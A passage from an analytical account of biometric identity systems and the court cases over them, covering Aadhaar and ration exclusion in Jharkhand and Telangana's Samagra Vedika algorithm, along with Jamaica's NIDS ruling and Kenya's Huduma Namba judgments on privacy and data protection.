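Two people tried to stop the change at the start. S. G. Vombatkere, a retired army officer, and Bezwada Wilson, a human rights activist, challenged the ordinance and the fees in 2019, and then the Act. They made three arguments, which Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance* summarises:

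- Companies and the state could use the checks to watch what citizens do in real time.
- Biometrics are a person's private property, so UIDAI may not trade in them.
- Companies would rely on details that no government official had verified at enrolment, which endangers national security.

The surveillance argument is the strongest. One safeguard the majority relied on in 2018 was that UIDAI does not know why anyone makes a check, but the company that requests the check does know, which weakens that safeguard. The property argument fits badly with the petitioners' appeal to dignity, since people can usually sell what they own.

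In July 2019 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to the first petition. That November it did the same for the petition against the Act and joined the two cases, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court agrees to hear challenge to validity of Aadhaar Amendment Act*. Supreme Court Observer still listed the challenge as pending in October 2025, with no hearing date. As in the first Aadhaar case, the delay makes the system harder to undo. By the time the judges hear this challenge, companies will have built their sign-up procedures around Aadhaar and can point to the cost of changing them.

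In June 2026 the Supreme Court sought the government's response to a petition by Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay, an advocate who wants to stop officials from accepting Aadhaar as proof of citizenship, address or date of birth. The Pioneer's *SC seeks Centre, States’ response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026) quotes his claim that illegal immigrants use the number to obtain other documents.

### The Jharkhand experiment

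The 2018 majority accepted the Attorney General's assurance that nobody would go hungry because of a failed fingerprint match. The best evidence on this comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where three economists studied compulsory fingerprint checks in ration shops. The checks began first in 87 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district), while the other 45 went without them until May 2017. The economists surveyed households in both groups to separate the effect of the checks from other changes in the state.

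Leakage, measured as the gap between the grain the government sent to dealers and the grain households received, was about 20% in early 2017 in the blocks without fingerprint checks. The checks did not reduce it, but they made rations harder to collect and shut some people out, most often widows, old people and manual workers.

The checks had little identity fraud to catch, since at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Dealers were mostly taking a cut from each family's grain, or recording a sale to a family that had received nothing. The petitioners in the Aadhaar case had told the judges that most losses happened in these ways.

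In July 2017 Jharkhand's government started using records from the checks to set dealers' monthly supplies, a step called reconciliation. If a dealer had recorded giving out 80 of 100 sacks, the government assumed that 20 were still in the shop and sent 80 the next month. The average dealer in the first group of blocks appeared to hold 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already sold theirs. The government deducted the missing stock anyway, and supplies to these dealers fell by about 38%.

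Over the four months that the policy lasted, 49% of the grain that the government held back came out of what families would have received, and the other 51% came out of what dealers would have kept. In the first month alone, an extra 1.6 million people, 13% of beneficiaries in those blocks, got no grain. The government dropped the policy after complaints from dealers and families, then brought it back in August 2018.

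The economists disagree about how to describe these results. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Jean Drèze and colleagues, whose own survey of 890 households had found "pain without gain", dispute that corruption fell. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they argue that the government recovered some grain that dealers had stolen earlier but did not achieve a lasting fall in theft.

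Drèze and colleagues have the better case on what the experiment showed. It randomized only the fingerprint checks, which had no effect on leakage. Reconciliation began in all the blocks in the same month, so the estimate of its effect depends on comparing the months before and after. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that the policy might have worked without hurting families if dealers had not been held responsible for earlier shortfalls. That is plausible, but nobody tried it in Jharkhand. Reconciliation also needs complete sales records, and Drèze and colleagues think that smart cards, which the Aadhaar petitioners had proposed, could supply these records more simply and reliably than fingerprints.

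The same survey data are relevant to the claim that deleting ration cards produced savings. In 2017 Jharkhand cancelled every card not linked to Aadhaar, without telling the holders, and its government later listed the removal of "fake" cards among its achievements. The government's own counts of deleted cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Most of the cards belonged to real households, and the holders who had not linked theirs tended to be poorer and of lower caste. One of the cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died on 28 September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

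Muralidharan and colleagues first released their study in February 2020, seventeen months after the judgment. The petitions for review were still pending, but the judges who dismissed them in 2021 did not address whether the assurances had been kept.

### Face scans for nutrition benefits

In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development extended biometric checks to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and young children who receive food through a national nutrition programme, some of the people least able to cope with a failed check. They must now pass facial recognition, which is intended partly to stop people from collecting the same benefit twice. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) reports that 76.9% had completed the check by August 2025. The other 23.1% risked delays, though they had not necessarily lost food, since some may not have tried yet. The childcare workers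 who carry out the checks reported families without phones, outdated Aadhaar photographs, failed scans and server outages.

The 2018 judgment gives these families an incomplete argument. The majority said that no child could lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number. A toddler whose face no longer matches an old photograph has a number, so a ministry could say that this protection doesn't apply. The judges also said, more broadly, that nobody entitled to a benefit should be denied it. That covers the child, but they set out no procedure for enforcing it. Kishwar and Goyal want the ministry to publish refusal rates and the outcomes of disputes, and to suspend the requirement wherever it shuts people out.

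Officials have not always followed even the judgment's clear prohibitions. The judgment barred schools from demanding Aadhaar, but in March 2025 the state of Telangana posted on social media, "No Aadhaar = No School Admission" (Rebelo 2025, *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*).

### Samagra Vedika and the cancelled ration cards

Aadhaar confirms a person's identity but not whether they are poor enough for a ration card. Telangana used Samagra Vedika, a record-matching system, to assess that. The state first built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest, and tried it on food rations the same year. By 2018 most state welfare schemes used it. Posidex Technologies, a Hyderabad company, developed the system.

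Three reporters, Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi, spent more than a year investigating Samagra Vedika. Al Jazeera published their findings in January 2024, and they also appear in the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). Telangana gives ration cards to families that earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in towns. Families are also ineligible if they own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or if a member has a regular job. The system searched up to 30 databases for signs of any of these and marked a family as ineligible if it found a close enough match.

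An official still formally made the final decision. Overruling the software was much harder than agreeing with it, because only overruling required reasons and evidence.

Bismillah Bee is a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her card in 2016 and left her renewal application undecided for four years. It rejected the application in 2021 because, according to the software, the family owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller who was then dying of cancer. The software had matched him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

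With help from ASEEM, a Hyderabad charity, Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials accepted that the software was wrong, but then told her, incorrectly, that the family's income was too high. By January 2024, she had been without subsidised food for more than seven years.

Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The total is about 2 million, which may explain why accounts of the case range from 1.9 to 2.1 million. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system by saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption. He had a point, since clerks who approve cards can take bribes to do so. But under the old checks, a family that was refused could at least ask the clerk why. S. Q. Masood of ASEEM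 told the reporters that local officials no longer knew the reasons for refusals.

### The Masood order

Masood challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court in 2020 through a public interest case. The court dismissed it on 18 March 2021 because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. Masood had complained that the state cancelled people's cards without hearing them, and lifting the lockdown did not resolve that. He appealed to the Supreme Court.

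His lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, argued there that the state had relied on a computer algorithm and wrong Aadhaar entries, had given nobody a hearing, and had violated the Puttaswamy ruling. The state's lawyer replied that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise. According to Deccan Herald, the judges said the state should have been more cautious.

On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India called the High Court's dismissal "cryptic". They ordered the state to check in the field every card it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. They also ordered the state's most senior civil servant to explain on oath what checks officials had made before cancelling the cards, and what they were doing now.

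The judges acted because families had lost their ration cards without a hearing. This fair-procedure argument succeeded without anyone having to prove how the software worked. The order does not mention Samagra Vedika or any algorithm, and the judges did not ask for the code, the matching threshold or the error rates. They also did not restore anyone's card while the checks went on, set a deadline or make up for the rations families had already missed. Like a structural interdict, the order required a repair and a report back to the court, but the judges did not first declare anything unlawful.

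The state carried out the court's order slowly and narrowly. The court had ordered checks on all the cancelled cards, but the only published results count applications from families who asked for a check. In Hyderabad, the supply office planned to recheck 163,000 rejected cards in 15 days, according to Siasat.com's *Hyderabad* (2022). Even if each inspector could visit 30 homes a day, that would have taken more than 360 inspectors. The official in charge said rain might delay the work.

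### What the 7.5% measures

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications, decided 205,734 and approved 15,471. The reporters concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, and contrasted this with its claim that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The 7.5% is correct as a share of decided applications, but a different denominator would give a different percentage.

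| Approvals (15,471) divided by | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| 205,734 applications decided | 7.5% | Share of decided applications that officials approved |
| 491,899 applications received | 3.1% | Share of applicants who had won approval by July 2022 |
| About 1.9 million cancelled cards | 0.8% | Approvals as a share of all the cards in dispute |

None of these figures is the system's error rate. There was only about one application for every four cancelled cards, so the applicants were not a fair sample of the families who had lost cards. The count leaves out eligible families who had moved away, given up or never heard about the recheck, which makes errors look rarer than they were. It also leaves out families who knew they did not qualify, which makes errors look more common, and nobody knows which group is larger.

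The state was also checking its own decisions. An official who believed the software could reject a family again, and the second rejection then counted as evidence that the first was right. Officials had responded this way when Bismillah Bee showed that the car record was wrong. A family that was poor in 2016 but slightly above the limit in 2022 would also fail the recheck, even though the state had been wrong to cut it off. Some of the cancellations had nothing to do with record matching, since the total starts in 2014, two years before Telangana used the software for rations.

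If officials had wrongly cancelled 7.5% of all 1.9 million cards, about 143,000 families would have lost food they were entitled to, or some 460,000 people at a little over three per card. The certain minimum is 15,471 families, or about 50,000 people. South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025) reports that Telangana had 9.56 million card-holding households in July 2025. Even 143,000 wrongful cancellations would equal only about 1.5% of that number, small enough to go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure.

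Officials have also quoted high accuracy figures. The Reporters' Collective (2020) reported that Ranjan said in 2019 he could assemble a person's digital footprint from one name with about 96% accuracy. In January 2024 he said the software was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, an improvement from 84%. Taken at face value, the 95% figure measures the share of ineligible applicants the software caught and does not count the eligible applicants it rejected.

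According to Masood, the state had told the Supreme Court that about a million people had reapplied after the deletions and that it was considering their applications. This is twice the July 2022 figure, but it came without a count of approvals. The case was still before the court in January 2024, when South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was also using Samagra Vedika to assess new applications.

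Many excluded families may since have got cards by another route. The Congress party, which had replaced the government that introduced Samagra Vedika, handed out more than 560,000 new cards in July 2025. In August 2026 it launched "smart" ration cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026). The election that changed the government explains this expansion better than the lawsuit does, because the court had ordered the state only to recheck old cards. In 2026, however, Justice Nagesh Bheemapaka of the Telangana High Court warned about the cost of welfare to the state and asked who should be responsible for removing ineligible people from the schemes (Telangana Today, 2026).

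### The code and the individual cases

None of the litigation forced the state to reveal how the software works. The IT department withheld the source code and even the data formats. When Masood asked in person, the food department sent him to the IT department, and a visit to the company produced no satisfactory answer about accuracy.

The secrecy matters more in Telangana than in some other countries' welfare systems. In Serbia and Jordan, officials decide eligibility from a social registry, a database of poor households. Amnesty International points out that in Telangana a machine-learning model also builds the registry, so an error can enter before anyone applies a rule about income or cars. Haryana, Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, among other Indian states, have built similar systems. Sambhav met the same refusal in Haryana, where a private start-up wrote the code for the state's family database.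 He told Rebelo that a court should decide whether a company's intellectual property outweighs a citizen's interest in knowing why a benefit stopped.

ASEEM also helped individual families sue, and four had filed petitions in the High Court by January 2024. One petitioner was Maher Bee, who lives in a rented flat with her husband and five children. The family applied for a card in 2018, and the state rejected the application in 2021 because it said they owned a four-wheeler. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he cannot drive. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible.

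The ruling gave her less than it seemed to, because she would receive a card only when the state next issued new ones. Until then she paid 10 rupees a kilo for rice that dealers had siphoned off from the same ration scheme, which cardholders could buy for three. She was a legitimate beneficiary, but software meant to protect the scheme from fraud had left her buying from these dealers.

### The unified card

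In 2026 Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, ordered a much larger system. A single "unified card" would carry each resident's complete welfare profile, and a new state identity number would link the records. The state would collect data on every family and add health profiles and the results of a 2024 survey of caste, income and political participation. An AI system would keep the profiles up to date and eliminate the "human interface" in welfare. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports these details and a letter of protest from ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi.

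The two groups mainly argue that only the state legislature can create an identity number for every resident and pool data that departments collected for other purposes. This argument won in Manila. The groups also want a published DPIA, a public audit of Samagra Vedika, and a human review before anyone loses a benefit, because a new law could defeat their main argument without bringing these protections. They also asked Reddy to carry out the Supreme Court's order of April 2022 and restore the families whom the state had wrongly excluded.

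In late July 2026 the state went ahead with a related project, an electronic Family Register set up by government order. It records each family's members, address and Aadhaar numbers under a family identification number. The Pioneer's *One family, one record* (2026) reports that Asaduddin Owaisi, leader of the opposition party AIMIM, welcomed the register. Its certificates count as proof in a revision of the electoral rolls, and he expected this to help poor people without other documents. Such a register can also make it easier to remove people from other official lists.

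One planned use of the unified card is to send death certificates automatically to the pensions database, so that the state can stop paying pensioners who have died. Haryana's family database, which was also meant to keep welfare records accurate, listed living people as dead, and they lost their benefits overnight.

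## 2019 to 2020: Jamaica and Kenya rule on national identity systems

Within sixteen months of the Aadhaar judgment, courts in Jamaica and Kenya had drawn on it to decide challenges to national identity schemes. In April 2019, three judges of Jamaica's Supreme Court, which despite its name is not the country's final court, struck down an identity law in full. In January 2020, three judges of Kenya's High Court let the government go ahead with an identity register, provided it first put proper rules in place.

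### Jamaica makes it a crime not to enrol

Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act became law on 8 December 2017, but the government had not brought it into force when Julian Robinson challenged it. Robinson was a member of parliament and general secretary of the opposition People's National Party. He supported a national identity system in principle, and his party had begun work on one decades earlier, but he objected to particular sections of the Act.

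In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), the Attorney General asked the judges to dismiss parts of the claim as "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right". Chief Justice Bryan Sykes replied that the law has no test for naked politics. The Attorney General also called the case premature, because the regulations and a data protection law were still to come. But Jamaica's constitution lets people sue over a right that the state is likely to infringe, so Robinson did not have to wait until officials had taken someone's fingerprints.

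The Act required every citizen, and anyone who had lived legally in Jamaica for at least six months of the year, to apply for enrolment. Anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse committed an offence. Parliament had softened the penalty: a conviction would not go on the person's criminal record, and a court could not jail someone for failing to pay the fine. Sykes still saw the penalty as "the ultimate coercive power of the state". The Attorney General argued that a compulsory system needs some means of enforcement. Sykes thought it remarkable, in a democracy, that the government had not considered persuasion a reasonable option. GISWatch, a series of reports on internet policy and rights, also identifies compulsion and the criminal sanctions as his particular concern.

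Jamaica's law would have required people to enrol even if they wanted nothing from the state, whereas India's Aadhaar Act in principle let such people stay out.

The database would have held each person's fingerprint and photograph, and officials also had to record their height, eye colour, addresses, parents, marital status and spouse's name. Officials could add iris or retina scans, vein patterns and blood type, and could take footprints, toe prints or palm prints from people who could not give the other biometrics. Religion, race and education were optional. Each entry would also list the person's tax, passport, driving licence, voter, health fund and welfare numbers. Every public body had to ask for the new national number or card before providing goods or services, except in emergencies, and private companies could ask for it too.

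Sykes concluded that the number would in time link all government databases, making it possible to profile people and track them by where they used it. He objected that the Act allowed this and that governments tend to use unchecked powers, though he did not accuse the government of planning to do so.

Sykes was less convincing on security. He wrote that the state had to reduce the risk of a successful hack to "no possibility", a standard no computer system can meet. Taken literally, it would rule out any central identity register, although he had said at the outset that the case was not about whether such a system is unlawful in itself. The defensible part of his argument is that the harm from a breach grows with the amount of data in one place, and that nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint.

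### Who has to prove what

Under older Caribbean case law, Robinson would probably have lost. Judges presumed that Acts of Parliament were valid, and challengers carried a heavy burden, which Sykes understood as proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2011 Jamaica adopted a new Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms, whose wording follows Canada's. It bars Parliament from infringing a right unless the infringement is "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". Sykes held that once Robinson had shown a likely infringement, the government had to justify it with cogent evidence, and that Robinson would win if the evidence was evenly balanced.

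This also explains why the Mauritian identity case was of little help to the government: the burden there had been on Madhewoo.

Sykes took his test from *R v Oakes*, a 1986 Canadian ruling on a drug law. The test's four stages (purpose, effectiveness, necessity and balance) are almost the same as those the Indian majority had used to uphold Aadhaar, so the test does not explain the different result. The burden of proof explains more of it. The Indian majority counted the petitioners' failure to suggest an alternative to Aadhaar against them, whereas the Jamaican government had to tell the judges what alternatives parliament had when it passed the law. To keep blood type in the database, for instance, the government would have had to show why a photograph and fingerprints were not enough.

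Sykes explained proportionality by quoting Justice Chandrachud, who dissented in the Indian case. Chandrachud had described a worldwide move "from a culture of authority to a culture of justification", in which the state must give reasons for using its power. The Indian majority could have accepted that description, but Sykes agreed with the dissent, and not the majority, on where to place the burden of proof. Justice David Batts, who sat with Sykes, devoted a separate part of his opinion to the Indian ruling.

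### The whole Act falls

Robinson had told the court that he was challenging specific sections and not the Act itself, but the court struck down the whole Act. Announcing the ruling on 12 April 2019, Sykes said that some provisions violated the Charter and that "what was left in the NIDS [National Identification System] Act could not stand", according to Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019). Without the sections Robinson had attacked, which created the database, compelled enrolment, assigned the number and made public bodies demand it, the identity authority would have had little to do.

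The government at first said only that it respected the ruling and would review it (Greaves, *Jamaican government to review Supreme Court ruling on NIDS*). It then went back to parliament with a replacement system, in *The National Identification and Registration Act, 2021*. Enrolment under the new law is voluntary, which removes the compulsion that Sykes had criticised most sharply. The statement of purpose is also narrower. The 2017 Act had set out to gather statistics on the "commercial, industrial, social, economic and general activities" of the population, while the new one mentions only the identity system, the authority that runs it and connected matters. The new Act has sections on secrecy and on its own review, but also on powers of search and seizure.

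The benefit to people will depend on whether banks and government offices keep accepting other documents. Justice Puno pointed out in Manila in 1998 that people cannot refuse a card if every agency asks for it.

### Kenya's single source of truth

Kenya's parliament created the National Integrated Identity Management System by adding a section to a 1949 law on identity cards. The amendment was part of an Act that changed many unrelated statutes, and it took effect on 18 January 2019. The system, better known as Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"), would hold the personal information of every citizen and registered foreigner, assign each a unique number and collect records from other agencies. The law defined "biometric" to include fingerprints, hand and earlobe geometry, iris and retina patterns, voice and DNA. It also added GPS coordinates to the details of a person's home.

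Karanja Kibicho, the senior civil servant at the interior ministry, gave the court practical reasons for the scheme. An earlier population register copied data from other agencies, including their errors. Another official said that birth certificate numbers were not unique and that criminals could use the identities of the dead. Officials therefore wanted to collect the information again, in person and with biometrics, to build what they called a "single source of truth".

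The Nubian Rights Forum, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights sued. On 1 April 2019 the High Court issued interim orders that partially permitted the project (Mutung'u and Satar 2020, *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY*). The judges let officials collect data but barred them from making enrolment mandatory and from analysing or using the data. More than 31 million people, about 65% of the population, enrolled. By the time of the hearing the government had spent 7 billion shillings of an expected 9 billion.

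The judges rejected the claimants' challenge to how parliament had passed the law. The claimants argued that the government had hidden a major change in a bundle of minor ones, and that the Senate should have voted on it. The judges found that the public had had enough time to comment, from April to June 2018, and that a national register was not a matter for the Senate.

### The experts and the system they had not seen

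Anand Venkatanarayanan, an Indian security researcher who had given written evidence against Aadhaar, testified for the Nubian Rights Forum. His main technical point concerned deduplication, the search for people who enrol twice. A looser matching threshold catches more people who enrol again years later, after their bodies have aged, but it also rejects more newcomers as duplicates of strangers. He cited a 2016 estimate that such false matches would shut out about 10 million Indians, 0.8% of the population, and said that the rejection rate rises as the database grows.

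This is because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it wrongly matched only one in ten billion pairs of people, the 31 millionth Kenyan to enrol would face a 0.3% chance of a false match, and about 48,000 people in total would be falsely matched when they enrolled.

Brian Omwenga, a software engineer who testified for the government, answered that Huduma Namba did not depend on a single fingerprint but would combine prints from all available fingers with a facial image, date of birth, parents' names and other details. He called the result "deterministic", meaning certain, and thought it impossible for the system to reject a genuine applicant. Combining more details reduces errors but cannot eliminate them. Twins with worn fingerprints, for example, would still have the same birth date and parents, and similar faces. Omwenga also contrasted the Kenyan system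 with Aadhaar, which he wrongly said relied solely on fingerprints. Aadhaar also uses irises and faces.

Another government expert, Muchemi Wambugu, said ageing does not distort fingerprints, because skin renews itself, and that manual work was unlikely to ruin every print on a person's weaker hand. India's IT ministry has since blamed old age and manual labour for failed fingerprint checks.

Neither Venkatanarayanan nor Omwenga had examined the system. Venkatanarayanan admitted under cross-examination that he had read no technical document about it and did not know what software it used. Omwenga had not helped to build its technical parts, produced no specification and did not know how the government encrypted the data. He also conceded that the claimants' worries about security, accuracy and misuse were legitimate. Jerome Ochieng, a senior civil servant at the ICT ministry who did know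 the system, testified that the government had not published its security policies. He also said it had carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but had not released the report. The DPIA was at issue in court again in 2021.

In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya accepted that combining several biometrics improves accuracy. The judges would not rule on whether the design was sound, saying this was beyond their "jurisdiction and capabilities". That is a fair limit for a court to set itself, but it meant that keeping the specifications secret did not hurt the government's case.

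The claimants did better with Thomas Fisher of Privacy International, a London campaign group, who gave evidence about identity systems in general. He warned that people without documents or readable biometrics lose services, that breaches of central databases are large and hard to repair, and that governments find new uses for data once they have it. The judges said his evidence persuaded them, and it supported their conclusion that the register needed its own rules.

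### DNA and GPS go, fingerprints stay

Article 31 of Kenya's constitution protects people from having information about their private affairs "unnecessarily required or revealed". The judges therefore asked whether each type of data was necessary for identification.

The judges declared the DNA and GPS requirements unconstitutional. Comparing DNA samples is slow and needs experts, so nobody can use DNA to check an identity on the spot, and the government admitted that it could not process DNA for the whole population. Using DNA is also intrusive. One witness gave the example of someone taking DNA from a coffee cup and matching it with a stored profile to learn who had drunk from it. The judges rejected the GPS requirement because the technology can track people without their knowledge and the state had shown even less need for it than for DNA.

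This part of the ruling was a minor loss for the government, because its witnesses had insisted that the enrolment form collected neither. The declaration covers only collection that no specific law authorises, so parliament could try again with a detailed statute.

The Kenyan judges adopted a passage from the Indian ruling that had upheld Aadhaar. According to that passage, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their fingerprints, faces and irises when the state uses them only for identification. This fits poorly with the judges' own finding, a few paragraphs earlier, that biometric data are sensitive, intrusive and in need of protection. The claimants had relied on Robinson's case, but the judges followed the Indian majority on the point that mattered most to the government.

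### Why the judges allowed the rest on a condition

The government's case was weakest on data protection. Kenya had no general data protection law when officials enrolled 31 million people. Parliament passed one in 2019, after the hearing had ended, and the judges called the parties back to argue about it. They found that the Act contained most of the right principles but that little of it was in operation. Kenya had no data commissioner yet, and important regulations were missing. The Act did not define a child, although the register would include children. No regulations governed how Huduma Namba operated or how officials should secure it, and the government gave no good reason for that.

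The judges concluded that collecting the data without such a framework unjustifiably limited the right to privacy. Their order left the government "at liberty to proceed", provided it first enacted an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". Cullen (2020), in *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*, described this as a halt, and the claimants' statement, the Nubian Rights Forum's *Kenya* (2020), carried the headline "Huduma Namba stopped!" But the order stopped the system only until new rules were enacted. Unlike a structural interdict, it did not require the government to report back. It also set no deadline and did not specify who would judge whether the rules were adequate.

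### The Nubian claim

The Nubians are a minority community that has long lived in Kibera, Nairobi. Fatuma Abdulrahman, an official of the Nubian Rights Forum, testified that Nubians got identity papers like other Kenyans until about 1990, when delays and refusals began. She linked these to the community's claim to land in Kibera. Scrutiny increased after the August 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Nairobi, and a 2014 security law gave vetting a statutory basis. Applicants from Kibera had to appear before a committee of officials, police, intelligence officers and one Nubian elder, which she said met only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. In 2011 and 2015, two African human rights bodies had ruled against Kenya over its treatment of Nubians.

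The government replied that it vetted all "border communities", which live on both sides of a frontier, to keep foreigners from getting Kenyan papers. It said that Huduma Namba involved no vetting. But adults needed an identity card to enrol, and Kibicho confirmed that officials did not register people without one. A Nubian adult whose card was delayed by vetting therefore could not get a number. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* warned that the system would exclude millions of residents.

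The judges rejected the discrimination claim because the vetting rules came from the 2014 law, which nobody had challenged in this case, and the new amendments treated everyone alike. They had quoted the constitution's ban on indirect discrimination, but they looked mainly at the wording of the amendments and gave little weight to what would happen when officials applied them together with the older rules.

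The judges also found the evidence too thin. Officials had turned away Ahmed Khalil Kafe, a former policeman with no identity card, when he tried to enrol at a mosque in Kibera. He said he had lost the card around 1972, but he had applied for a replacement only in November 2018, and his affidavit also dated the loss to four years earlier. The judges called his account inconsistent. They also took a 2017 letter from the chairman of the Nubian Rights Forum, thanking the registration bureau, as a sign of a contented community. He had explained it as goodwill towards officials the group was working with. Abdulrahman said the group had helped more than 3,200 people apply for documents, which could equally suggest that many Nubians could not get them without help.

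The judges accepted that people with no documents or poor fingerprints might lose access to services. They said regulations should provide for these people, but the risk was not enough to make the system unconstitutional. The privacy claimants had an easier task because they could point to a missing regulation. The Nubian claimants had to prove how officials treated people and how a system not yet in use would treat them.

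### Strike down or repair

The constitutional texts explain only part of the difference between the two outcomes. Kenya's constitution also requires the state to justify limiting a right, so the challengers in Nairobi could rely on the same burden of proof that helped Robinson. But under Article 31, judges must ask which information is unnecessary, so they can easily reject DNA collection and allow fingerprints.

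Whether enrolment was compulsory mattered more. Jamaica's statute made it an offence not to enrol. In Kenya, the interim order had already made enrolment voluntary, officials had deleted the word "mandatory" from the form, and the claimants produced no one whom officials had forced to give data. The judges therefore found that people had consented. The order protected Kenyans in 2019 but weakened the claimants' case in 2020. Parents could still face prosecution for failing to register a child. The judges noted that the government had not answered this complaint, but they did not mention it in their final orders.

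The two schemes were also at very different stages. Jamaica had enrolled nobody under the Act, so striking it down disrupted no service. A similar order in Kenya would have put the records of 31 million people and a 7-billion-shilling investment in doubt, and the government stressed the money at stake. The judges' summary of their findings cites neither figure, so any influence on the ruling can only be inferred. The Indian majority had openly given the difficulty of enrolling hundreds of millions of people again as a reason to validate what the government had already done.

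The faults also called for different remedies. Robinson objected to what the Jamaican Act required, and more regulations would not have cured a duty to enrol. The Kenyan judges objected mostly to gaps that the government could fill. One of the claimants, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, had sought a ban on the system "until policy, legal and institutional frameworks compliant with the Constitution" were in place, which was close to the order the judges made.

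## 2020 to 2026: data protection law and Kenya's digital identity cards

In January 2020 the High Court allowed Huduma Namba to go ahead once the government put adequate rules in place. By November the government believed it had done so. It had issued data protection regulations for civil registration, and Immaculate Kassait took office as Kenya's first Data Commissioner on 16 November. Two days later Fred Matiang'i, the interior minister, announced that officials would start issuing Huduma Cards, the identity cards tied to the Huduma Namba number. President Uhuru Kenyatta and his wife received the first ones.

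Anyone who thought the new rules were inadequate had to file a new case. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that researches and litigates on the constitution, filed one within a week, joined by Yash Pal Ghai, a constitutional scholar who had enrolled in the register. Their main complaint was that the government had launched the cards without a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). They did not ask the court to reconsider whether Kenya needed the register.

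### What Section 31 requires

Kenya's Data Protection Act came into force on 25 November 2019. Its Section 31 applies when the nature, scope, context and purposes of an operation make it likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Whoever processes the data must then carry out a DPIA before starting. The document must contain:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
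- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the people whose data it covers;
- the measures planned against those risks, including security, and to show that the processing complies with the Act.

The second item resembles the proportionality test that judges apply, except that the body that wants the system does the assessment. In a serious assessment of an identity register, that body would have to explain why officials need a central store of fingerprints and what happens to a labourer whose prints the scanner can't read.

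Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* argues that an impact assessment should come first and shape the main choices, such as whether to use biometrics at all and what people must show to register, and that it should stop some proposals at the concept stage. By the time Katiba sued, Kenyan officials had already made most of those choices and collected the data.

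### Who could bring the case

Kassait, the new data commissioner, opposed Katiba in the case, siding with the ministries she regulated. She first objected that Katiba should have complained to her before going to court. Kenyan law bars the High Court from reviewing an official decision until the complainant has used the other remedies provided by statute, unless the court grants an exemption. The Data Protection Act lets an aggrieved person complain to the commissioner, who has 90 days to decide. Katiba and Ghai replied that she had been in the post for only a few days and had not shown that she had even a desk.

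The judge, Jairus Ngaah, upheld the objection against Ghai. Ghai's data were in the register, so he could have complained to Kassait, and he had not asked the court for an exemption. Katiba had no data in the register and therefore could not use the complaints procedure. Ngaah held that it could still sue, as a public-spirited body raising a matter of public interest, and it went on to win. This makes it safer for later claimants to sue through an organisation, or at least to ask for the exemption at the start.

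### Why the Act covered data collected before it

Officials had collected the fingerprints in the spring of 2019, months before the Act existed. The government and Kassait argued that Section 31 therefore did not require a DPIA, because it created a new duty after the collection had ended and courts presume that parliament does not attach new duties to past acts. The argument is reasonable, since nobody can do a prior assessment of something already finished. But it fit poorly with the state's evidence in the first Huduma Namba case that it had already done a DPIA.

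Ngaah accepted the presumption but held that parliament can override it, in express words or by necessary implication. He found that implication in the Act's purpose of giving effect to the right to privacy in Article 31 of the constitution. Because that right dates from the constitution, not the Act, he reasoned that the state already owed people this protection when it took their fingerprints, and that Section 31 added nothing to its burden. He said the state had chosen "to put the cart before the horse" and had to accept the consequences. On fairness, he said he would stand "with the individual or the citizen against the might of the state".

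His second ground was that the government could not reargue whether the Act applied to the Huduma Namba data, because the 2020 judgment had held that it did and nobody had overturned that finding. Kassait had weakened her own case by relying on the Act's complaints procedure while denying that Section 31 applied.

The second ground is stronger. Taken literally, the first would mean that every public body and company that collected high-risk data before November 2019 had breached a duty that no statute had yet set out. Ngaah could have reached the same result on a narrower basis. The government was using the data to produce and issue cards in November 2020, a year after the Act began, so an assessment was arguably due before that step, regardless of when officials had taken the fingerprints.

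### The orders and the appeal

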